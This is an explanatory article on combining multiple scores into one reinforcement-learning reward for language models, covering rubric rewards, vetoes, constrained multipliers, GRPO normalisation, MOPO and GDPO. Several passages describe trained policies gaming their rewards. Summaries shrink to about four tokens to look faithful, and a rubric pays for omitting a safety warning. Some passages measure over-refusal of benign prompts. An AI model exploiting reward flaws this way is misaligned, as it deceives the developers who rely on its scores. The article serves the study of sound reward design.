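| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
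| Rubrics written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics add 8.1 points to direct rating without reference answers and 4.2 points with them. Reference answers add 7.8 points when shown to a direct rater and 3.9 when used to write rubrics, so the benefits of rubrics and reference answers partly overlap. A developer who already has good reference answers should use them to write the rubrics, since rubrics written without them did no better than showing the reference answers to the grader.

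Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than rating against a reference, but a difference of 0.3 points can't support that claim. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about one point, before counting any variation between training runs. The 1.1-point difference between model-written and physician-written rubrics is also too small to be informative. Still, the physicians' rubrics had no visible advantage even on a test graded with physicians' rubrics.

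Writing criteria for each question seems to help even when the writer knows no more than the grader, so the gain over direct rating doesn't seem to come from a strong model passing its medical knowledge to a weaker grader through the rubrics. In a similar experiment without references, rubrics written by GPT-4o-mini, which was also the grader, gave 32.7%, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model gave 31.9%.

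The study's baselines are language models that rate one response at a time, not reward models fitted to preferences, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat preference training.

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for scoring the criteria separately. Its method needs no reference answers from people. A model writes eight responses to a health question, and a frozen copy of the model merges them into one answer, then writes at least five yes/no criteria describing that answer. The reward is the share of criteria that a response meets, as judged by GPT-4o. On HealthBench, all three models trained this way did better than when the reward was a judge's verdict on whether the response matched the merged answer. Two of the three did about as well as when trained with physicians' rubrics. However, a mistake shared by all eight responses can end up in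 the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric to see which ones mattered. Training on all the items gave 37.2%, and training on only the Essential ones gave 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write, because it has to predict which mistakes another model will make.

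The wording may have contributed. They report phrasing pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that satisfying the criterion raises the score. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If a grader answers yes and the formula adds 0.9, a response earns a higher reward for leaving out the warning. A developer should check every negative criterion against the sign of its weight.

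### Required, bonus and penalty criteria

Some criteria describe what every answer must do, while others describe a welcome extra or a fault. Mehta and colleagues put them into three groups and combine them as

r = (share of required criteria met) + α · (share of bonus criteria met) − β · (share of penalty criteria violated)

An empty group contributes zero. The intention is that leaving out a bonus item costs nothing and that merely avoiding a fault earns nothing.

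Under GRPO, moving a yes/no criterion from penalty to bonus leaves every advantage unchanged, provided its weight stays the same. The share of penalty criteria violated is one minus the share respected, so the penalty term equals β times the share respected, minus β. Every response to the prompt has the same "minus β", so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. Similarly, leaving out a bonus item lowers a response's advantage if others in the group included it. The labels still help people read the scores, and they would affect an algorithm that compares rewards across prompts or applies a cut-off.

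The formula changes the weight of each criterion, sometimes unexpectedly. With ten required criteria and one bonus criterion at α = 0.5, each required criterion is worth 0.1 and the bonus is worth 0.5, as much as five required criteria.

Mehta and colleagues tested rubric rewards by training Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. On held-out prompts, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a model about 60 times larger without this training. Scores also rose on two outside tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. MultiChallenge uses multi-turn conversations, although every training prompt had a single turn.

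In this experiment all the criteria were required and both α and β were zero, so the gains provide no evidence for bonus or penalty terms. Mehta and colleagues leave further study of these asymmetric terms to future work. The gains also come from a single training run and are measured only against an earlier version of the same model, so another reward on the same prompts might have done as well. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data.

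They also trained a larger model, GLM 4.6, as an agent in a simulated company. Its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. Rubrics can therefore reward long sequences of actions as well as single answers.

### Six criteria and two answers

For the warfarin question, a developer might choose four required criteria, one bonus and one penalty. A language model grades the required criteria and the bonus, and a program counts the words for the penalty.

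Answer A advises against ibuprofen unless the user's doctor has approved it, explains the bleeding risk and suggests paracetamol. It treats the headache as routine and is 130 words long. Answer B is 90 words long and says a few ibuprofen tablets are fine despite some extra risk of bleeding. It names paracetamol as the usual alternative and adds that people who take it regularly may need an extra clotting test. It also tells the user to get emergency help for a sudden, severe headache.

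| Criterion | Type | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless the user's doctor has approved it | Required | 1 | 0 |
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | Required | 1 | 1 |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | Required | 1 | 1 |
| Advises emergency help for a sudden, severe headache | Required | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions extra clotting tests for regular paracetamol users | Bonus | 0 | 1 |
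| Stays within 100 words | Penalty | 0 (violated) | 1 (respected) |

With α and β both at 0.2, the rewards are

A: 3/4 + 0.2 · 0 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.55

B: 3/4 + 0.2 · 1 − 0.2 · 0 = 0.95

The weighted average used by Gunjal and colleagues ranks the two answers in the same order. Suppose the first and fourth criteria are Essential, the second and third Important, the fifth Optional and the sixth a positively phrased Pitfall. The weights then add up to 4.6. Answer A scores 2.4 out of 4.6, for a reward of 0.52, and answer B scores 3.6, for a reward of 0.78.

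Both formulas give the higher score to answer B, which approves the dangerous drug. If these were the only two responses in a GRPO group, B would have an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, so training would make B more likely. Every verdict in the table is correct, so a better grader would not help. The fault is in the aggregation rule, which lets brevity and an extra detail make up for wrong advice. The separate scores make this fault easy to find, whereas a single grade of 8 out of 10 for B would have hidden it.

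### Checks to run before training

The most important check is whether the grader agrees with experts on each criterion. Two or more experts should label the same sample of responses, so that the developer also learns how often experts agree with each other. An average over all the criteria can hide poor judgement about drug advice behind near-perfect word counting. Raw agreement can also mislead. If 95 of 100 answers meet a criterion, a grader that always answers yes agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every failure.

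The developer should therefore measure false passes and false failures separately, on a sample with plenty of failing answers. With 50 failing answers, a measured false-pass rate of 10% has a standard error of about four points. Language models can do poorly on this kind of test. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary language-model grader reached an F1 score of only 0.515 against human labels, while a grader fine-tuned for the task reached 0.728. The F1 score combines false alarms and misses.

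Mehta and colleagues also use a test that takes less work and exposes unclear wording. The person who writes a criterion grades a response by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict reverses, and check that the grader's verdict reverses too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. Another useful test is to reword the criterion without changing its meaning, since Chen and colleagues report that verdicts often change with the wording.

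Testing the grader only on ordinary responses won't show how it scores strange ones. The developer should also test it on irrelevant answers, plausible errors and reasoning without a conclusion, as Yu and colleagues did. Blank answers and responses consisting only of a claim to meet every requirement are also worth including.

The developer can also check the criteria against the starting policy's responses. If all the responses pass a criterion, or all fail it, the criterion contributes nothing to the first updates. One that they all pass may still be worth keeping to guard against later decline, and one that they all fail may be worth keeping because the policy may learn to meet it. If two criteria receive the same verdict on nearly every response, they may be measuring the same thing, and the developer should merge them or divide the weight between them.

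Finally, experts should rank some complete answers so that the developer can compare their ranking with the one the rewards produce. Rubrics can fail this test badly. In one study of legal work that Chen and colleagues describe, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between answers. In another, rubrics that a language model had written without much care reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judging answers from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

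Passing the ranking test doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further to predict which of two responses people had preferred, its average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on instruction-following prompts, its criteria matched those written by experts less closely, with F1 falling from 46.3 to 38.1. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The ranking score didn't reflect this loss, so an expert still has to read the criteria.

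## Combining the scores into one training signal

In the warfarin example, a weighted sum ranked the dangerous answer first. Other ways of combining scores limit how far a high score can make up for a low one.

Suppose a policy can explain a blood test to a patient in three ways, and graders score each explanation from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for clarity. Explanation A scores (10, 0) because it is entirely correct but no patient could follow it. Explanation B scores (4, 4) because it is flawed in both respects but usable. Explanation C scores (0, 10) because it is easy to read but wrong.

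### Why no weighted sum ranks B first

With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, the rewards are

A: 10w

B: 4

C: 10(1 − w)

B beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats C only if w is above 0.6, so no weight makes B the best of the three. B is still on the Pareto front, because neither A nor C is at least as good as B on both objectives.

This happens because B lies in a concave region of the front, below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5). *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that no linear weighting favours solutions in such regions. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would rank it first.

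Taking the minimum of the two scores ranks B first, with rewards of 0, 4 and 0 for A, B and C. If the three explanations form one GRPO group, an equally weighted sum gives A and C advantages of +0.71 and B an advantage of −1.41. The minimum gives A and C −0.71 and B +1.41, so the same scores push the policy in the opposite direction.

A weighted sum lets the policy give up any amount of one objective for enough of another, at a fixed rate. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where a weighted sum is appropriate because prices supply the rate. In a language-model reward, a weighted sum suits less important qualities such as tone and layout, where trading a little of one for a little of another harms nobody.

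### Average outcomes and single answers

A policy that writes explanation A half the time and explanation C the other half averages (5, 5), which is better than B on both objectives. But every patient then gets an explanation that is either unreadable or wrong.

The mixture beats B if the designer averages the scores on each objective and then takes the minimum, because it gets 5 and B gets 4. If the designer takes the minimum for each response and then averages, the mixture gets 0. Hayes and colleagues call the first criterion *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. For a weighted sum, the two always agree, so designers who have only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them.

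They give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. They also note that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines, even if the average outcome were good.

A chat assistant's user usually sees one answer to a question, so the rule for combining scores should normally apply to each response. Ordinary GRPO training already does this, because it computes a reward for each response before averaging. Averages are the right target for quantities measured across the whole service, such as the share of legitimate requests the model refuses or its total computing cost.

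### Rules that limit the trade

The table applies each rule to the three explanations, with a for accuracy and c for clarity.

| Rule | Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5a + 0.5c | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gate | a + c if a is at least 4, otherwise a | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Veto | a + c, but 0 if either score is below 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Threshold, then maximise | c if a is at least 4, otherwise a − 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
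| Strict priority | 11a + c, for whole-number scores | 110 | 48 | 10 |
| Constraint on average clarity | a + λ(c − 4), with a moving λ | 10 − 4λ | 4 | 6λ |
| Minimum | the lower of a and c | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns | √a + √c | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 |

**Gate.** A *gate* counts one score only if another reaches a threshold. In the example, C earns nothing for clarity because it is wrong. Gates suit an objective that has no value without the other one. For instance, a designer might reward brevity only in correct answers (the next section covers the effects). The gate works in only one direction, so A still ranks first because its accuracy can make up for its missing clarity.

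A **veto** cancels the whole reward when a response does something unacceptable. In the warfarin example, a veto on approving ibuprofen would cut answer B from 0.95 to 0 and leave answer A at 0.55. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train a model that answers questions about images. Half the reward is for a correct final answer and half is for the weighted share of positive criteria met, so a correct answer that meets criteria carrying 80% of the weight earns 0.9. Each rubric can also list pitfalls, such as a common hallucination, and one confirmed pitfall cancels both halves of the reward. If the grader times out or returns something unreadable, the veto doesn't apply.

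That last provision matters because a false alarm can wipe out a good response's entire score. If a rubric has three vetoes and the grader wrongly reports each one 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of clean responses lose their whole score. In V-Rubrics, the grader receives the response and the criterion but not the image, so a mistake in a written pitfall can trigger the veto on a correct response. The model's average on four benchmarks rose from 66.25 to 67.74 when the rubric score was added to the answer reward. But Tian and colleagues did not test the veto separately, and they used a different batch size for the rubric training, so the gain isn't evidence that the veto helps. Vetoes suit serious violations that a grader detects reliably.

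**Threshold, then maximise.** This rule treats one objective as a requirement and maximises another once the response meets it. It suits standards where doing better than required has no value, such as a word limit. The policy can give up everything above the threshold, so in the example accuracy can fall from 10 to 4 without lowering the reward. The ranking also depends on the threshold. B ranks first when it is 4, but at 5, with the formula adjusted to match, the rewards become 0, −1 and −5, and A ranks first.

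The formula in the table still scores a response with an accuracy of 3 higher than one with an accuracy of 1. A simpler version would give every failing response 0, but the policy would then learn nothing from a prompt if all the responses in its group failed. Vetoes have the same problem on prompts where the policy nearly always breaks the rule, and so does taking the minimum score when every response scores zero on at least one objective.

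Under **strict priority**, the second objective only breaks ties on the first. If accuracy (a) and clarity (c) are whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the formula 11a + c gives this ordering, because a one-point gain in accuracy outweighs even a ten-point loss in clarity. When the first score is finely graded, ties are rare and the second objective seldom affects the result. The rule therefore works best when the first objective is pass or fail.

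Using the minimum score as the reward encourages improvement only in the weakest score. Raising B's accuracy from 4 to 9 would not change the reward while its clarity stayed at 4. The rule also compares the two scores directly, so a 4 has to mean roughly the same thing on both scales. *Tchebycheff* rules are similar, but they minimize the largest weighted shortfall between each score and its ideal value.

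Adding the square roots of the scores is a softer version. The first four points on an objective add 2 to the reward and the next six add only about 1.2, so neglecting an objective lowers the reward sharply, but high scores on others can still make up for it. Both rules suit objectives that a response must meet together, such as accuracy and clarity for the patient.

### Constraints with a moving multiplier

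A developer may find it easier to say that at most 10% of responses should be harmful than to say how much harmlessness is worth in units of helpfulness. The developer can turn such a limit into a constraint, maximising one objective while keeping the average of another above a threshold. A *multiplier* λ sets how heavily the constrained score counts. It rises while the policy breaks the constraint and falls, though never below zero, while the policy meets it. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models, contrasts this adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, whose effect depends heavily on a hand-chosen weight.

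In the example, suppose the aim is to maximise accuracy while keeping average clarity at 4 or more. With λ at 0, A earns the most, so average clarity falls toward 0 and λ starts to rise. At λ = 1, A and C both earn 6 and B earns 4. Above 1, C earns the most, so average clarity rises above 4 and λ falls. λ settles near 1 or oscillates around it, and the policy writes A about 60% of the time and C about 40%. This policy averages 6 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, which satisfies the constraint, but no patient gets a usable answer.

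For any given λ, the reward is a weighted sum, so B never ranks first. Adjusting λ finds a weight that meets the developer's target, but it can't reach trade-offs that no weighted sum ranks first. If every response has to meet the standard, the designer needs a threshold or a veto.

There can be several constraints, each with its own multiplier, as in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed and moving weights in one formula:

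(sum of fixed weight × score over the soft objectives) + (sum of multiplier × score over the hard objectives)

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested constraints inside GRPO and found two ways they can fail without any visible error. The policy was a small vision-language model, and the budgets allowed harmful help on at most 10% of harmful requests and refusals on at most 10% of benign ones. After every step, each multiplier changed by

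0.5 × (measured rate − budget)

within limits of 0 and 10. A measured harm rate of 14% would therefore raise the harm multiplier by 0.02 per step.

One failure occurred because the grader's refusal scores were too high on average. Graders mostly need to rank responses correctly, but a budget depends on the absolute level of the scores. Han's grader gave an average refusal probability of 18% on benign prompts where the labelled rate was 2%. The refusal budget therefore appeared to be exceeded throughout training, so its multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing when meeting the harm budget required more refusals.

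The other failure came from GRPO's normalisation. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the grader's probability that the response is harmful. Raising λ from 0 to 3 quadruples both the gaps between the responses' rewards and their standard deviation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same and the higher λ has no effect on the policy.

Han corrected the grader's average using labelled training responses. One fix for the second problem was to normalise each objective separately and then apply the multiplier. Across three training runs, the rate of harmful responses to new adversarial prompts averaged 8.9% with standard GRPO, 7.6% with the uncorrected grader and 4.8% with both fixes. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a set of 100 prompts, but stayed at or below 2% on a set of 400.

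The budgets applied to training prompts and held only roughly on new ones. With budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, harm on held-out prompts was 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, so tighter budgets reduced harm, but the model still exceeded the 5% budget.

### MOPO, a constrained method in detail

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, develops a method called MOPO that learns from a fixed dataset. Each record holds two responses to a prompt and a separate judgement for each objective, such as which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. The developer chooses a primary objective to maximise and sets a floor under each of the others. With one secondary objective, the problem is to maximise

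(average of p) − τ · (drift from the reference model)

while keeping the average of q at or above b. Here p is the probability that the policy's response beats a comparison response on the primary objective, q is the same probability for the secondary objective, and b is the floor.

For a given multiplier, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( (p(y) + λ · q(y)) / τ )

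where π₀ is the reference model. This is the exponential formula from preference training, with a second term added. Suppose one response has p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, and another has p = 0.5 and q = 0.6. With λ at 0, the formula favours the first, by 0.7 to 0.5. With λ at 1, it favours the second, by 1.1 to 1.0.

Training repeats three steps. The algorithm first makes a pessimistic estimate of q, because overestimating q from a small dataset could make a broken constraint look satisfied. It then adjusts λ, raising it if the estimate is below the floor. Finally, it trains the model to imitate the responses in the dataset, giving more weight to those the ideal policy would make more likely.

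Setting the floors is the hardest part. Agnihotri proves that sufficiently high floors guarantee a solution on the Pareto front, if a solution exists, but finding such floors requires knowing points on the front. In practice, MOPO resets each floor at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of the score of an earlier version of the policy. If that version won 60% of comparisons on harmlessness and the fraction is 0.9, the new floor is 54%. The earlier version also becomes the new reference model.

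This is convenient, but the floor depends on the model's recent performance, so it isn't a safety standard. If the policy falls to 54%, the next floor could be 48.6%. A developer with a safety requirement to meet would have to keep the floor fixed.

On small artificial problems with known solutions, MOPO found the expected policies or came close to the true front. Agnihotri then trained language models to act as assistants and to summarise Reddit posts, and scored the results with separate reward models. The table shows part of a test with three assistant objectives.

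| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| PARM, one model that takes preference weights as input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat PARM on two objectives but lost on harmlessness. Both avoided the collapse that came from training on helpfulness alone.

All of these objectives are preferences. In the one test with a stated standard, responses had to fall within a range of lengths. Agnihotri reports that the mean length fell inside the range each time and that helpfulness improved. But answers can average 100 words when half are 20 words long and half are 180, which is the same kind of mixture as A and C.

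Agnihotri presents constraints as a way to reach parts of the Pareto front that weighted sums miss. This can be true in the toy example that introduces MOPO, where the constraint applies to each output, but MOPO itself constrains an average. Once MOPO's floor, reference model and multiplier λ stop changing, a weighted sum with the final λ as its weight would have the same ideal policy. MOPO's practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess that weight.

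### How training can depart from the rule

A rule for combining scores defines which policy would be best, but training may not find that policy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared their own method of combining objectives with nine existing ones, including weighted sums, multipliers and a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. The objectives for maths problems were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy dropped well below its peak while another objective improved.

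Eighteen of those runs used two models from the Qwen2.5 family. On a Qwen3 model with the same training procedure, only the weighted sum had the problem, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule. One Qwen2.5 model reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives. In a summarisation experiment, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, since four tokens can contain few errors, but they covered almost none of it.

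Lu and Jiang prove that a single small update improves an objective if, among the responses the policy currently writes, those with a higher combined reward also tend to score higher on that objective. With 30% of the weight on accuracy and 70% on clarity, responses A, B and C earn combined rewards of 3, 4 and 7. Their accuracy scores are 10, 4 and 0, so accuracy falls as the combined reward rises, and if the policy writes all three equally often, the next update lowers accuracy. The condition does not cover later updates, and it did not predict the declines on the maths problems.

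### Whether one number can be enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, expressed as a single number. They wrote that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

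Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single number is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They argued that weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its goals change, while an agent that has only received the total lacks the information to do so. In their account, animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst even though evolution selects for reproduction alone.

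The objection about concave regions applies to weighted sums, but not to every way of combining scores into a single number. The minimum is also a single number, and it ranks B first. For any finite set of responses, a designer can assign each response a number so that the numbers reproduce any complete ranking. For example, 11a + c reproduces strict priority on whole-number scores. The impossibility result for priority orders requires scores that vary continuously.

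The limitation returns when rewards are averaged over many responses. Losing one point of accuracy on 5% of responses to gain one point of clarity on all of them raises the average of 11a + c, but it violates strict priority. More generally, the average reward of a mixture always lies between the rewards of its parts, so no reward assigned to single responses can rank the even mixture of A and C above both A and C. Someone who cares about the lower of the two average scores would rank it there. This gap rarely matters for a chat assistant whose users each see one answer, but it does matter for goals that concern the whole set of answers, such as fairness between groups of users.

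Even if a suitable number exists, a designer may not find it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, relying on one would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually guess a combined reward, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineers see only the combinations they happen to try, and they make trade-offs that the people affected should make.

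A single number also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. With one combined value, the engineers can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, they might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. They could then check whether that estimate was wrong or whether the reward gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

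For language models, this is a reason to keep the separate scores even when the algorithm needs one reward per response. A developer can combine the scores for the update and still record each one. If a policy alternated between A and C, the records would show repeated zeros on each objective, while the combined reward would still average 5.

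## Setting the weights and checking that training obeys them

The weights in a multi-objective reward function determine how much of one objective can be traded for another. If correctness and staying under a length limit are worth one point each, a wrong answer within the limit scores the same as a correct answer that exceeds it. Few developers would accept that trade, so they should work out what their weights imply before training. Each objective's influence during training can still differ from its stated weight, and developers can measure the difference.

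### The indifference test

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test based on three outcomes: a safe default, a risk that pays off and a risk that goes wrong. The designer finds the probability p of success at which the reward makes no distinction between the default and the risk:

reward(default) = p · reward(success) + (1 − p) · reward(failure)

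One published reward, for a car crossing an intersection, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. If a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway across earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1. The equation becomes

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore ranks crossing above waiting even if the car crashes on 16% of its attempts. A penalty of 10 looks large beside a prize of 1, but it is far too small. To accept at most one crash in 1,000 attempts, the designer would need a penalty of about 1,800.

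Knox and colleagues were able to apply the test to nine published driving rewards, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. The other two allowed one collision per 0.11 km and one per 1.02 km. None of the nine required driving safer than that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, by the paper's rough estimate.

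For a chat assistant, the safe default might be to decline to answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. For a question about a drug dose, the developer might want that threshold to be 95%, which requires a penalty of 19 for a wrong answer, because 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

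The same arithmetic works for length. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w for staying within the limit. An answer within the limit that is correct with probability a earns a + w on average, and a longer one that is correct with probability b earns b. The longer answer earns more only if b exceeds a by more than w. This is impossible when w is 1, and when w is 0.25 the extra length has to raise the chance of being correct by more than 25 percentage points. A developer who would give up at most five percentage points of accuracy for brevity should set w at 0.05.

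Objectives are easier to weigh against each other if they share a unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money for driving, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Tone and formatting have no such price, but a developer can also fit weights to examples that people have ranked. All eight groups that described their driving reward design to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by hand until the policy seemed satisfactory. Weights found this way may suit only the algorithm and the length of training used to find them. Knox and colleagues accept such adjustments if the policy's behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want, but not if the aim is just to help the algorithm.

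### Why influence differs from the stated weight

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an objective affects the update only if those responses score differently on it. Its influence is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores within a group. Suppose a test score carries 70% of the weight and typically varies by 0.05, while a length check carries 30% and varies by 0.45. The products are 0.035 and 0.135, so the length check has almost four times the influence of the test score.

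A reward's spread depends partly on its scale. If correctness is scored from −3 to 3 and format is scored 0 or 1, correctness can change an equally weighted total by six times as much as format can.

The spread in an objective's scores can also vanish. Suppose correctness has 90% of the weight and brevity 10%. If all 16 responses are correct, they differ only in brevity, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as if brevity had all the weight. Han's multiplier on harm had no effect for the same reason. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that received a small extra reward at every step. Training collapsed even though the coefficient on that reward had fallen to about 0.07, because normalisation had cancelled the coefficient.

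A standard's difficulty matters because a policy that almost never meets it rarely produces two responses that differ on it. Before training, one small model wrote tool calls in the required format 4.7% of the time. At that rate, a group of four responses contains a compliant one about 18% of the time. In the other 82% of groups, all four responses fail, so the policy can't learn the format from them, however heavily format is weighted.

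Correlated objectives reinforce or cancel each other. Two criteria that always agree act as one criterion with double the weight, as with the repeated items in the sodium bicarbonate rubric. Criteria that pull in opposite directions can shrink the spread of the total almost to zero, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that dividing by such a small number amplifies noise. Take four responses with these scores:

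| Response | Quality | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.01 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | −0.58 |

A difference of 0.01, which could easily be grader noise, determines the whole update.

The mix of training prompts also acts as a weight. The technical report *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) gives an example from Metis-1.6, a pair of language models built by a single researcher. In one training stage that encouraged short responses, 75% of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks that the model could solve with a brief checklist, and none were science questions. By step 198, the larger model had improved from 71.1% to 84.5% on a test of instruction following, but it had dropped from 52.0% to 43.4% on graduate-level science questions and from 60.0% to 40.0% on AIME,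 a mathematics competition. Vollmer blames the mix of prompts for teaching the model to treat hard science questions like formatting tasks.

### Normalising each objective separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, change the order of operations. GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the total. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each objective within the group first, then adds the results with their weights:

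A₁ = (r₁ − group mean of r₁) / (group standard deviation of r₁), and likewise for the other objectives

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Finally, it subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch of prompts and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds objectives. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

The paper's motivating example has two responses and two pass-or-fail objectives, so each response scores a total of 0, 1 or 2. The advantages below use the sample variance, which divides by one less than the group size, and leave out the batch step.

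| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |

GRPO reinforces a response equally whether it passes one check or both. GDPO reinforces a response twice as strongly if it passes both, which Liu and colleagues consider the more accurate signal.

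They describe the identical advantages as lost information. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores for image captions, proving that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two captions with the same total. For example, a caption with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.3 gets the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. But if the weights reflect what the designer wants, captions with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. GDPO in effect changes the weights by dividing each one by its objective's spread within the group, so the penalty for breaking a rule varies from prompt to prompt.

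GDPO also doesn't always separate responses that GRPO treats alike. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO gives every response an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues expect non-zero advantages.

Experiments are therefore better evidence than the number of distinct advantages. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using four responses per prompt. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in order and 0 otherwise. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five training runs.

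| Training method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the standard deviation lowered accuracy by only a point, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would have missed that the model never produced the required format. The relative size of the reward differences may explain this failure. When four responses have equally good tool calls and differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation makes the format difference comparable in size to the correctness differences on other prompts. Without that step, it remains small compared with them.

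GDPO's advantage was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, with 40.9% accuracy against 39.2% and 82.2% correct format against 81.6%. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same training data and a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO scored higher at 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% to 32.6%) but lower at 3 billion (35.6% to 36.3%). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few processors, reports four failed runs with GDPO and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct instead. GDPO is worth trying, but it isn't a safe default.

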